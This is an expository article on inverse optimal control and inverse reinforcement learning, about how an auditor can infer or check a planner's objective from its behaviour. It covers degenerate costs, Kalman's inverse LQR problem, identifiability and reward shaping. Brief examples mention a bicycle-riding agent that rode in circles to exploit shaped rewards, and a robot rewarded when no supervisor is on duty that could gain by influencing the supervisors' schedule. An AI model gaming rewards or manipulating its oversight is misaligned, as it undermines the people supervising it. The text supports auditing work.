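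Other costs fit because they restate the observed behaviour. In another of the paper's examples, a system on a flat disc has to reach the centre as fast as possible. An observer sees one journey, from the western edge due east at full speed. The true cost is 1 per unit of time, but the squared difference between the system's velocity and "full speed due east" fits equally well, because it is zero throughout the journey. Pauwels and colleagues point out that this cost captures only a constant feature of that one journey. The square of the system's north–south speed would fit too, because the system never moved north or south. From the southern edge, minimising the true cost would send the system north at full speed, but halving the speed of that trip would halve its total north–south cost.

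Real observers usually have a finite set of samples, each consisting of a position and an action. For this case the paper gives a formula that fits any sample whatever: for each observation, take the squared distance from the observed position and the squared distance from the observed action, and multiply all of these together. For a cart that moves by −4 at 8 metres and by −2 at 4 metres, the cost is

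(x − 8)²(u + 4)²(x − 4)²(u + 2)².

The cost function is never negative and is zero at both observations, so neither observed action could have had a lower cost. However, it is also zero at 8 metres for every other action, because the factor (x − 8)² is zero there. It would have fitted just as well if the cart had moved in the opposite direction. Using (x − 8)² + (u + 4)² for the first observation and a similar sum for the second fixes this, because the cost is then zero only at the observed pairs. But an analyst could write such a formula for any data. Pauwels and colleagues compare the problem to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible curve passes through every point in a sample but fails to predict new ones.

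A regularity in a system's behaviour can also produce a spurious cost function. If the system always moves at full speed, so that u is always 1 or −1, then (1 − u²)² is always zero. It would also be zero for a system that moved back and forth at full speed forever.

Inactivity is especially hard to interpret. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, note that always choosing the action a = 0 is optimal under both the cost a² and the cost a⁴. Neither cost is completely degenerate, since both penalise any movement, but they can lead to different behaviour once the system has a reason to move. Suppose it must travel 2 metres, in one step or two, and each step adds 5 to the cost. With a², one long step costs 9 and two short ones cost 12, so the system takes the long step. With a⁴, the long step costs 21 and the short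 ones cost 12, so it takes the short steps. An observer who had only seen the system at rest could not have predicted which it would do.

### What the usual remedies assume

Normalisation works less well for sequences than for the heating plan. Requiring the absolute values of a formula's coefficients to add up to 1 excludes the zero cost but allows −xu, which is as empty as −2xu. In their longer paper, Pauwels and colleagues therefore apply the condition to the penalties for poor actions. An action's penalty is the amount by which the total cost rises if the system takes that action now and behaves optimally afterwards. Under −2xu this is zero for every action in every position, so requiring the penalties to average 1 over some region excludes it. The proof assumes that the system can travel between any two points of that region in a limited time. For a system that can move in only one direction,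 they show that even the zero cost can meet the condition. Even where this assumption holds, the condition does not exclude (1 − u²)², because that cost penalises slow movement.

Wang and colleagues impose a similar condition to exclude constant costs. If every step costs 1 and each step counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, every possible behaviour has a total cost of 10. Their condition, in effect, requires the true cost to make some behaviour worse than optimal. They then prove that the observed actions become optimal under the recovered cost as the data accumulate. However, the recovered cost approaches the true one only if a single cost fits, and they leave the question of when only one cost fits to future research.

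A preference for short formulas, known as sparsity, made a large difference in the experiments of Pauwels and colleagues. In three of their four two-dimensional tests, the candidate cost function had 70 coefficients and the method had only 20 observations. Without a penalty on the size of the coefficients, the method did not recover the true cost function in any of the four tests. With a well-chosen penalty, it recovered all four accurately, and it still did reasonably well when the researchers added noise to the actions.

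This assumes that the true cost is short in the terms the analyst uses. The cost (x − 3)² has one term if position is measured from the 3-metre mark, but three terms, x² − 6x + 9, if it is measured from zero. The strength of the penalty also matters, and Rouot and Lasserre (2017) object in *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* that nobody knows the right strength in advance. Researchers in the earlier experiments could compare each answer with the true cost, which an auditor cannot do.

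Rouot and Lasserre prefer to restrict the search to a short list of permitted terms. In one test the true cost was 2x₁² + ½x₁x₂ + x₂² + u², and a list containing those four terms recovered it exactly, with an error of about 0.000005. When they left out u², the error rose to 0.31 and the coefficient of x₁x₂ came out as −2.31 instead of ½. A large error therefore suggests that the list is too short.

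A list that is too long is harder to detect. In another test, a system with two controls, u₁ and u₂, had to reach its destination in the shortest time, which it did by keeping u₁² + u₂² equal to 1 throughout. Given only constant and squared terms, the method found a cost function equivalent to time, with an error of about 0.04. When the researchers also allowed fourth powers, it returned (1 − u₁² − u₂²)² with an error of zero, a cost function they describe as "purely mathematical with no physical meaning". Anyone who chose the answer with the smaller error would have chosen the meaningless one. Extra terms do not always cause this problem, and adding fourth powers in the first test changed nothing.

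Observing more journeys can rule out some of these objectives if the journeys go somewhere new. A second journey on the disc, from the southern edge at full speed, would rule out the objective based on north–south speed, because a slower trip would have scored better under it. A fixed limit on the formula's length also eventually rules out the product trick, because each new observation adds 4 to the formula's degree. But no set of routes to the origin can rule out −2xu, because every such route is optimal under it.

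Even within a sensible family of costs, any amount of data may not be enough to identify a system's cost if the system always runs at a limit. Pauwels and colleagues consider a traveller with a top speed of 1 that incurs a cost of 1 + (α/2)s² per unit of time on its way to the origin, where s is its speed and α is the weight on effort. Each unit of distance takes 1/s units of time, so it costs 1/s + αs/2, which is lowest at s = √(2/α). A traveller that moves at half its top speed therefore has α = 8. But when α is below 2, the ideal speed is above the limit, so the traveller moves at top speed. An observer who sees this learns only that α is between 0 and 2, and further journeys can't narrow the range because they will all look the same.

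Data from varied problems can be much more informative. *Uniqueness and reconstruction of reciprocal constitutive generators from equilibrium response maps* (2026) studies systems that divide a total u into two parts, v and u − v, so as to minimise rΨ(v) + Ψ(u − v) for an unknown function Ψ. The cart, which divides 8 metres into the distance it covers and the distance it leaves, is an example in which Ψ is the square. Each observed division gives one equation relating the slope of Ψ at two points. The paper proves, without assuming a formula for Ψ, that the responses across the whole family of problems determine the slope everywhere, up to a constant factor. The result requires Ψ to be the same in every problem, so an auditor would have to know that the planner's cost function stayed the same while its circumstances changed.

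### Testing an objective against other behaviour

These cases suggest that an auditor can test any inferred objective by checking whether it would also have fitted quite different behaviour. The auditor lists several things the system could have done but didn't, such as standing still or going the wrong way, and uses the model to calculate how each would have scored under that objective.

For the cart at 8 metres with equal weights of 1, the observed move to 4 costs 32. Standing still costs 64, jumping straight to zero also costs 64, and retreating to 12 costs 160. The objective would have been wrong if the cart had done any of the other three. The cost x² − (x + u)² fails this test because it gives 64 for every route to zero. The alternatives should include whatever the auditor is most worried about, because an objective can penalise dithering and still not penalise harm. Passing the test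 also doesn't show which of the remaining objectives is right. In the heating example, the costs 3 and 1 and the costs 10 and 9 both penalise switching the pump off, by 12 in one case and 6 in the other.

The repaired product formula would pass this test, because it penalises everything except the data. To detect this, the auditor has to test the method that produced the objective, for example by keeping the recorded positions, reversing all the recorded actions and running the inference again. If the method fits the reversed record just as well, its fit to the real record is not evidence that the system has an objective of that kind. For the same reason, a perfect fit to one corner of the heating problem is not evidence that the planner minimises a linear cost, since every corner is optimal for some linear cost. If the auditor already knows from the code that the cost is linear, the corner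 still narrows down the prices.

The same comparison is useful for an objective that the auditor has read in the code. Suppose a delivery robot's cost includes a guardrail term that adds 5 points for entering a playground and, because of a carelessly chosen formula, subtracts 5 points for leaving it. When the auditor compares a route across the playground with one around it, both starting and ending outside, the term adds nothing to the total cost of either, even though it looks like a deterrent in the code.

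## What a linear-quadratic planner's actions reveal about its cost

An auditor learns most from comparing an inferred objective with the written one when only one objective fits the behaviour. For many planners, nobody can say in advance whether only one will fit. The linear-quadratic regulator is an exception because its best action is a fixed linear function of the state, and it is possible to derive which quadratic costs lead to that function.

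### Kalman's question

In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) took some simple cases and worked back from an optimal policy to the cost functions it minimizes. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) gave a complete analysis for linear systems with a single input. He looked for all the quadratic costs under which a given controller is optimal, and found that some stable controllers are not optimal under any quadratic cost.

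Suppose a 1-kilogram trolley rolls without friction along a track. Its state is its distance x from a mark and its velocity v, and a motor pushes it with a force u. The controller applies u = −k₁x − k₂v. The first term pulls the trolley toward the mark like a spring, and the second slows it like a brake. The trolley settles at the mark if k₁ and k₂ are both positive.

Kalman's test uses the return difference. Imagine cutting the feedback loop at the motor, sending in a steady oscillation, and subtracting what comes back around the loop from what went in. A stable controller is optimal exactly when the result is at least as large as the original oscillation at every frequency, which means that feedback never amplifies a disturbance. For the trolley, the square of the return difference at frequency ω is

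1 + k₁²/ω⁴ + (k₂² − 2k₁)/ω².

This is at least 1 at every frequency only if k₂² is at least 2k₁. The same expression gives the weights in the cost. If the weight on u² is 1, the weight on x² is k₁² and the weight on v² is k₂² − 2k₁. A controller with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2 therefore has weights of 1 on x² and 2 on v². With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the trolley overshoots the mark and then settles. The weight on v² would then have to be −1, which rewards speed, so no cost that only penalises distance, speed and effort produces this behaviour.

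So evidence can refute the claim that a controller minimises a cost of this kind. But the test depends on the form of the cost. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) explains that Kalman's negative answer applies when the cost is the sum of one quadratic term for the state and another for the input. In *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) also allow products of state and input. They prove that every stabilising linear controller is then optimal for some cost that is positive whenever the state or the input is not zero. In general, there are infinitely many such costs.

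The cart from the earlier examples, which moves a chosen distance u at each step, shows how large this concession is. Suppose it always moves by −1.5x, so that it goes from 8 metres to −4, then to 2, then to −1. No cost of the form qx² + ru², summed over an infinite horizon, leads a planner to overshoot like this, but x² + 2(u + 2x)² does. Its second term penalises every move except one to the mirror image of the cart's position on the other side of the mark, and −1.5x is the best compromise between that move and staying close to the mark. This cost is a legitimate quadratic, but it explains the overshooting by including a preference for it.

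One of Zanon and Bemporad's two proofs makes this explicit. For a controller u = −Lx, it starts from the cost (u + Lx)², which penalises any departure from what the controller already does, and then converts it into a cost that is positive everywhere except at zero. They wanted such a result because engineers often have a linear controller that works well and want to replace it with MPC only so that they can enforce limits. The method gives these engineers a stage cost under which the planner behaves exactly like the old controller as long as no limit is active.

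An auditor who opened the code of such a planner would find an objective that somebody had derived from the old controller's behaviour. Infinitely many matrices would reproduce that behaviour, so Zanon and Bemporad choose the one with the best numerical properties for the solver. The auditor would be wrong to read a trade-off between comfort and energy into those numbers. The choice of matrix still matters, though, because it affects how the planner departs from the old controller when it reaches a limit.

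Kalman had asked for all the costs, and even without products of state and input there is usually more than one. Take the trolley with k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2. Both of these stage costs lead to it over an infinite horizon:

(x + v)² + v² + u²

(x − v)² + v² + u²

The two costs differ by 4xv. Like the cost −2xu in the earlier example, this term has the same total along every route from a given starting point to the mark, so nobody watching the trolley could tell the two costs apart.

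### Counting unknowns

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, September 2026) examines the same ambiguity in planners that replan at every step. The observer knows the dynamics and the horizon, and sees K states and the action the planner took in each, but not the later actions in each plan. The diagonal entries of the action-weighting matrix must add up to 1, which removes the ambiguity of scale. Besides squares and products, the stage cost may include linear terms, which can, for example, move the target away from zero.

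With n state variables and m inputs, the first action always has the form u = Mx + b. The matrix M has mn entries and b has m, so m(n + 1) numbers determine the planner's policy at that horizon. If the cost has p unknown numbers, and p is greater than m(n + 1), different costs must share the same policy. K observed actions supply only Km numbers, so p also can't exceed Km if the observer is to recover the cost. If the cost has no linear terms, b is zero and the limit of m(n + 1) falls to mn.

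A cart that balances a pole with a single motor has four state variables (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation), so n = 4 and m = 1. A general quadratic cost on the state has ten weights, four on the squares of the variables and six on the products of pairs. Even if the observer knows the weight on effort and that there are no linear terms, the policy supplies only four numbers from which to infer these ten weights. There are therefore at least six independent ways of changing the cost that the observer can't detect, however long they watch.

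More motors would help. A quadratic cost on n state variables has n(n + 1)/2 weights, which is at most mn only if m, the number of inputs, is at least (n + 1)/2. A system with four state variables would need at least three inputs before its actions could reveal the whole state cost. Documentation can also help. If it shows that the designers used no products of different variables, the pole-balancing cart has four unknown weights, and four observed actions might be enough to find them. But a problem can satisfy these necessary conditions and still have several solutions.

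Jin and colleagues get an exact answer by treating the hidden part of each plan as an additional unknown. A cost fits an observation if the observed first action can be continued into a plan that is optimal under that cost. The true cost is identifiable exactly when it is the only one that fits every observation. These conditions are polynomial equations, so a computer can list the solutions when there are finitely many.

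Linear terms create another ambiguity. Suppose the one-step cart has known weights of 1 on distance and effort, but it comes to rest 2 metres to the right of the mark. It may be minimising (x + u − 2)² + u², which sets the target at 2 metres. Or it may be minimising (x + u)² + (u − 2)², which keeps the target at the mark but penalises any move other than 2 metres to the right at each step. Both costs give u = 1 − x/2, which brings the cart to rest at 2 metres. Jin and colleagues prove that when all the linear terms are unknown, no amount of observation can separate them, and that further observations add no information to a single exact one.

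Changing the planner's horizon does distinguish the cart's two objectives. When the planner looks two steps ahead instead of one, the cart still comes to rest at the 2-metre mark under the first cost, but about 67 centimetres from it under the second. An observer who had picked the wrong cost would have predicted every action correctly until the horizon changed.

### Why longer observation adds so little

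The formula u = Mx + b also determines which observations are worth collecting. Suppose the trolley obeys u = −x − 2v. At 8 metres and at rest, it applies a force of −8. At 4 metres, moving at −2 metres per second, it applies no force. Halfway between these states, at 6 metres and −1 metre per second, it must apply −4, the average of the two forces. Any cost that reproduces the first two actions also leads to a policy of the form Mx + b, so it must reproduce the third, and observing that action rules out no further costs.

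The general result uses the affine hull of the observed states. For two states, this is the whole line through them, extended in both directions, and for three states that are not in a line it is the plane through them. Any state x in the hull can be written as

x = x₀ + μ₁(x₁ − x₀) + μ₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

for some numbers μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Applying the policy to both sides gives

u(x) = u(x₀) + μ₁[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] + μ₂[u(x₂) − u(x₀)] + …

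The right-hand side contains only actions the observer has already seen, so a new state inside the hull adds no information about the cost, and every cost that fits the data predicts the correct action there. If the observer knows there are no linear terms, the same argument covers the linear span of the observed states, which is larger because it also includes every line from a state through zero.

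For the pole-balancing cart, the hull of five well-chosen states is the entire state space, and four are enough if there are no linear terms. Once the planner's actions in those states have been recorded exactly, further exact records rule out no more costs. If the measurements are noisy, further observations still help average out the errors, but they only improve the estimate of M and b. As long as the horizon stays fixed, M and b determine the planner's actions from any starting point, but they may not determine the cost.

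Costs that fit the log may predict different actions outside the hull. Jin and colleagues prove that the error in a predicted action is at most the distance from the hull multiplied by the size of the error in M. If an aircraft's log covers only level flight, the possible error grows in proportion to the nose's pitch. An auditor would therefore learn more from a few minutes of unusual flight than from another thousand hours of level flight.

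All this assumes the policy is a single linear rule. A planner with limits on its actions follows different rules in different regions, depending on which limits are active, so records from one region don't guarantee correct predictions in another.

### Predicting with the wrong cost

The guarantee inside the hull applies to a planner whose dynamics and horizon stay the same. Jin and colleagues also tested what happens when the horizon changes. Like the trolley, their system had two state variables and one input, and it planned ten steps ahead. They recorded a single run of eight states and actions. The weight on effort was known and there were no linear terms, which left three unknown weights in the state cost. The policy could supply only two numbers, so recovering the true cost was not guaranteed. The method did not recover it, and the estimated matrix differed from the true one by 0.24,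 or about 11 per cent of the true matrix's size.

They then used the estimated cost to plan with horizons of four and two steps, and compared the first action of each plan with the real planner's at 1,000 new states. As a baseline, they fitted the gain directly to the recorded actions without inferring a cost. A third method inferred a cost but treated the eight actions as one eight-step plan.

| Method | Mean error, horizon 4 | Mean error, horizon 2 | Horizon 4, noisy data | Horizon 2, noisy data |
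|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred cost, with replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Inferred cost, as a single plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Direct policy fitting | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

In the noisy tests, each recorded action had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the typical action. The noise largely hid the difference between the two methods that inferred a cost, but both still performed much better than direct fitting.

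Direct fitting did badly because a fitted gain stays the same when the horizon changes. The one-step cart with equal weights has a gain of 0.5, which rises to 0.6 with a two-step horizon and to about 0.62 for very long horizons. Someone who had fitted 0.62 to a cart with a very long horizon would still predict 0.62 after its owners cut the horizon to one step, but could have planned again with the new horizon if they had inferred a cost instead. Wang and colleagues report a related advantage for nonlinear systems, where estimating the policy through the structure of the cost is more robust than reconstructing the policy directly. Direct reconstruction is vulnerable to states unlike those in the data.

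Jin's experiment shows that an observer can usefully predict a planner's actions without finding its true cost, even in conditions the data did not cover. But I would not conclude that the difference between the inferred cost and the true one can always be ignored.

The estimate happened to be fairly close to the true matrix, but the theorem doesn't limit how wrong the predictions for a different horizon could have been with another matrix that fit. The two trolley costs show how much the predictions can differ. They lead to identical behaviour over an infinite horizon, but with a horizon of one second, a planner using (x + v)² + v² + u² starts by pushing a stationary trolley towards the mark, while one using (x − v)² + v² + u² starts by pushing it away.

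This is because the xv term cancels out only if the trolley has time to reach the mark. Over a short horizon, it leaves a term in the final value of x², which penalizes ending far from the mark under the first cost and rewards it under the second.

### The part of the plan that nobody sees

The same fact suggests a way to recover more of the cost. The planner's gain changes as fewer steps remain in the plan. The two-step cart uses a gain of 0.6 for its first move and would use 0.5 for its second. MPC carries out only the first move and then replans, so an outside observer sees the same gain every time. An auditor with access to the planner could log the complete plans, including the actions the planner discards.

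*Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that only one state-cost matrix could have produced a finite plan if the observer knows how the controlled system behaves at every step and the plan has at least n + 2 time points. Six time points would be enough for the pole-balancing cart, whose first actions alone leave at least six directions undetermined.

However, uniqueness depends on what the observer knows about the terminal cost. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) shows that when a system has fewer inputs than state variables, an analyst can move part of the stage cost into the terminal cost without changing any action. For the trolley, subtracting 2xv from the stage cost and adding x² to the terminal cost adds the same amount, the starting value of x², to every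 plan's total. Yu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the terminal cost is a known multiple of the state cost. An auditor who can read the terminal cost in the code doesn't need that assumption.

A planner's actions may not determine its action costs either. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the state and terminal costs and sees how the gain changes throughout the plan. It proves that the matrix of action costs is then unique exactly when the rows of the gain, one for each input, are linearly independent over the whole plan. Otherwise, it gives a formula for all the matrices that fit.

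Suppose two identical motors push the trolley and the planner minimises their effort, u₁² + u₂². It always divides the force equally, so the two rows of the gain are the same. An observer can recover the cost of the motors' combined effort exactly, but can't learn the penalty on the difference between their forces. Adding any multiple of (u₁ − u₂)² to the cost wouldn't change the planner's actions, because the two forces never differ. That penalty would matter if one motor failed, since the planner would have to use the other alone, and how much force it applied would depend on the penalty.

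### Unique in theory, lost in the noise

An objective can also be identifiable but impossible to recover in practice. The trolley's weight on v² is k₂² − 2k₁, and these two terms may be almost equal. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 1.42, the weight is 0.016. If a measurement error raises the estimate of k₂ to 1.43, the inferred weight becomes 0.045, nearly three times as large. If the error lowers the estimate to 1.41, the inferred weight becomes negative, and the observer concludes that the controller is not optimal for any cost of this kind. Both errors are less than 1 per cent of the gain, and the trolley's motion would look almost the same in all three cases. The weight on x² is much less sensitive to measurement error because it is k₁².

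Yu and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a "conditioning index". They calculate how strongly each change of a standard size in the cost, other than rescaling the whole cost, would violate the optimality conditions along the observed behaviour. The index is the smallest violation. If it is zero, some such change violates none of the conditions, so the cost is not unique (provided that the true state cost penalises every departure from zero). If it is positive, the cost is unique within the family they study, but if it is also very small, some quite different cost almost fits.

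Their error bound limits the relative error in the estimated cost to 2μ/(c − μ), where c is the index and μ is the most that noise disturbs the optimality conditions. For μ = 0.01, the limit is about 22 per cent when the index is 0.1 and 200 per cent when it is 0.02. The bound gives no guarantee when the index is 0.01 or below.

In the experiments, the observer had to infer the dynamics as well as the cost. For a system of two masses joined by springs, increasing the number of demonstrations from 30 to 1,000 reduced the squared error in the cost from 0.064 to 0.016. In another test, on a system with four state variables and two inputs, the method could use only the first 3 per cent of the plan to infer the cost. It still recovered the dynamics well, with a squared error of 0.066, but the index for the cost fell to 0.056, and both the estimated cost and the trajectories predicted from it became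 much worse. An outside observer of an MPC system faces a similar restriction, because the system carries out only the beginning of each plan.

The estimation methods may partly explain why these trajectories were poor when the predictions in Jin's experiment were good. Jin and colleagues looked for a cost that reproduces the observed actions. Yu and colleagues looked for one that comes as close as possible to satisfying the optimality conditions. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, warn that the second approach, popular for its speed, can return completely different weights after a very small amount of noise. This can happen because a nearly flat cost has small derivatives everywhere, so it comes close to satisfying the conditions even at actions far from its minimum.

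Bečanović and colleagues study human movement, where an analyst might ask whether people reach for an object in a way that minimises joint torque, hand speed or jerkiness. The standard method is robust but slow. It tries a set of weights for these quantities, solves the whole planning problem with them, and compares the resulting movement with the recorded one. Their version searches for the weights and the movement at the same time. In simulations of a two-jointed arm, it tolerated very large amounts of noise and ran 15 times faster than the standard method. It leaves out limits on the actions, which would complicate the calculation.

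Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, do include such limits, for linear systems whose cost is a weighted sum of known terms plus a fixed penalty on effort. They prove that a small change in the weights produces a correspondingly small change in behaviour. An observer with slightly wrong weights will therefore still predict nearly the right actions, which helps explain why predicting actions is easier than identifying the weights. Identifying the weights from behaviour requires an extra condition. If every small change in the weights alters the behaviour to first order, no other weights close to the true ones fit the data, though distant ones still might. If the misfit also grows at least as fast as the square of the distance from the true weights, the error in the weights is at most proportional to the noise, but the constant of proportionality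 can be very large when the misfit grows slowly.

An auditor who has the code can check which parts of the written objective the planner's behaviour could confirm before collecting any data. The auditor changes the written weights slightly, separately and in combination, and simulates the planner each time. If a change alters the actions by less than the sensors can detect, records of the planner's behaviour will not confirm that part of the objective.

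## Shaped rewards and the experiments that tell them apart

Many planners have neither linear dynamics nor a quadratic cost. A warehouse robot, for example, may have to choose between two corridors, one of which sometimes has a pallet in the way. Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A reward R(s, a, s′) applies when action a takes the system from state s to state s′. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. The best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

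These processes have a counterpart to the stage cost −2xu, which had the same total along every route to the origin. The counterpart also works when outcomes depend on chance, but it relies on a particular discount factor, so an auditor can often detect it by changing the discount.

### Rewards that cancel

Developers who train a system by trial and error often add small rewards for progress, because a single reward at the end of a long task gives the system little to learn from. These extra rewards can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 attempt to train a system to ride a bicycle to a goal. The developers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

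Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this term to the reward for each move:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of these terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The addition changes the total by the same amount whatever the system does and whatever happens by chance, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and his co-authors also proved that, apart from changes of scale, any other addition may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

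Suppose a robot can wait where it is or move along a chain from A to B to C, where its task ends. Its original reward is 2 for moving from B to C and zero for everything else. Now add shaping with γ = 0.9, Φ(B) = 5 and a potential of zero at A and C:

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Wait at B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
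| B to C | 2 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −3 |

Entering B now earns 4.5, and the shaping term subtracts 5 when the robot leaves. The robot still goes straight to C, because that earns 4.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8, exactly what it earned before. If it stopped at B forever, the small penalties for waiting would eventually cancel the 4.5. Someone who read the last column would wrongly take B for the goal and C for a place to avoid.

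### What a single environment leaves open

If a system always takes its highest-scoring action, its choices don't show how close the other actions' scores were. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) therefore studies entropy-regularised agents, which receive a bonus, scaled by a number λ, for varying their actions. These agents take every action some of the time and better actions more often, so the frequencies reveal the gaps between the actions' scores. If λ is 1 and an agent turns left three times as often as right, turning left scores higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

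Even perfect knowledge of these frequencies doesn't determine the reward. Cao and his co-authors prove that an observer can pick any value function v whatever, and exactly one reward will be consistent with both v and the observed policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected v of the next state)

The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 entries. The action frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so they give only 300 independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state.

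In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues combine this result with that of Ng and his co-authors and conclude that potential shaping is the only addition to the reward that leaves such an agent's policy unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the rewards for situations that never arise are also undetermined. Economists had met the same obstacle when inferring preferences from people's choices, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result partly to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar.

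### Changing the discount

Suppose an auditor reruns the chain's planner with a discount factor of 0.5 and the same table of rewards. Under the original reward, the robot at B still moves to C, because moving is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0. Under the shaped reward, moving to C is worth −3, but waiting forever is now worth −0.5 − 0.25 − 0.125 − … = −1, so the robot stays at B. Any discount factor below about 0.83 has this effect.

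No other shaping of the chain would escape detection under both discounts. To do so, it would need a potential Φ for the discount of 0.9 and a potential Ψ for the discount of 0.5 that produce the same number for every move:

0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = 0.5Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)

When the robot waits, s′ and s are the same state, so the equation makes Ψ one fifth of Φ in every state. Substituting this into the equation for the move from A to B gives 0.8Φ(B) = 0.8Φ(A), so Φ(A) = Φ(B). The move from B to C likewise gives Φ(B) = Φ(C). The potential is therefore the same in every state and can only add a constant to every reward.

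Cao and his co-authors prove a general version of this. An observer can recover an entropy-regularised agent's reward up to a constant by watching the agent pursue the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns "sufficiently different" into a condition that a computer can check. For n states, there are 2n unknowns, which are the values of each state in the two environments. Each state-action pair gives one equation, because its reward must be the same in both environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of these equations are independent.

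Rolland and his colleagues found the required 35 independent equations in each of 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions. They also recovered the reward in a grid of 100 squares, whether they changed only the discount or only how often the agent moved at random.

The leftover constant is harmless only if the rewards never stop. If the chain's robot receives an extra 1 for every step until it reaches C, going there at once earns 3, but waiting forever earns 10.

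The rerun at 0.5 also shows that an auditor can't tell from the table alone whether B is a goal. The table is equivalent to a reward for reaching C when the discount is 0.9, but not when it is 0.5, so an auditor who approved the table at 0.9 would have to review it again if anyone changed the discount. Developers can avoid this by having the code recalculate the shaping term from the current discount, because the term then cancels out at any discount.

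Like the trolley's xv term, the shaping may fail to cancel if the horizon is short. At the original discount and with no terminal cost, a planner that looks eight steps ahead from B scores waiting at about −2.85 and moving to C at −3, so the robot stays. With nine steps, waiting scores about −3.06 and the robot goes to C.

### Changing the model

Whether a new environment exposes shaping depends on how the code stores the reward. Suppose the door between A and B jams, so the robot stays at A whenever it tries to move. If the code calculates the shaping term from where the robot ends up, the attempt earns 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the shaping still cancels. If the code instead stores a fixed reward of 4.5 for "move from A", the robot earns 4.5 for every failed attempt and pushes against the door forever.

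The two-environment theorem applies to rewards stored by state and action, like that fixed entry. Cao and his co-authors point out that shaping based on the next state cancels in every environment with the same discount, so changing the model alone won't expose it.

Experiments of this kind can't rule out some other rewards. Suppose a robot's reward includes 3 points for each step when no supervisor is on duty, and the robot can't influence the supervisors' schedule. It gets the same points whatever it does, so the term doesn't affect its behaviour. Rolland and his colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves entirely on its own, observing any number of agents can't identify the reward, even up to a constant. The supervisor term would start to affect the robot's behaviour once the robot could influence the schedule, for example by sending emails.

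The theorems also require the reward to be the same in both environments. This is hard to guarantee for an animal or a person, because a new environment may change what they want. The observer also needs accurate estimates of each environment's transition probabilities. Rolland and his colleagues show that, with four actions and a discount of 0.9, the largest error in those estimates must be less than about 40% of a number that measures how far the equations are from losing their independence. Two discounts as close as 0.9 and 0.89 would usually make that number very small, so the estimates would have to be very accurate.

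### Choosing the experiments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how few environments an observer would need to identify an agent's reward if the observer could design them. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent always takes a best action, with no bonus for varying its actions.

Their method begins with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the agent can only stay in its state or switch to the other one in the pair, so it settles in whichever has the higher reward. All the pairs fit into one experiment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst. In each remaining state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best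 and worst states. The observer worsens the odds each time the agent gambles and improves them each time it stays. The odds at which the agent switches between gambling and staying give that state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 27 experiments, ten for each of the two tournaments and seven for the gambles. The total grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Because the agents do not vary their actions, the method can't determine the overall scale of the rewards. It also can't detect an agent whose rewards are all equal, since such an agent might do anything.

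Amin and Singh consider such complete control of an environment unrealistic, so they also studied an experimenter who can only add walls to a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. By moving the walls, the experimenter can find that the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away. They propose choosing each new maze so that even the least informative response would rule out as many rewards as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

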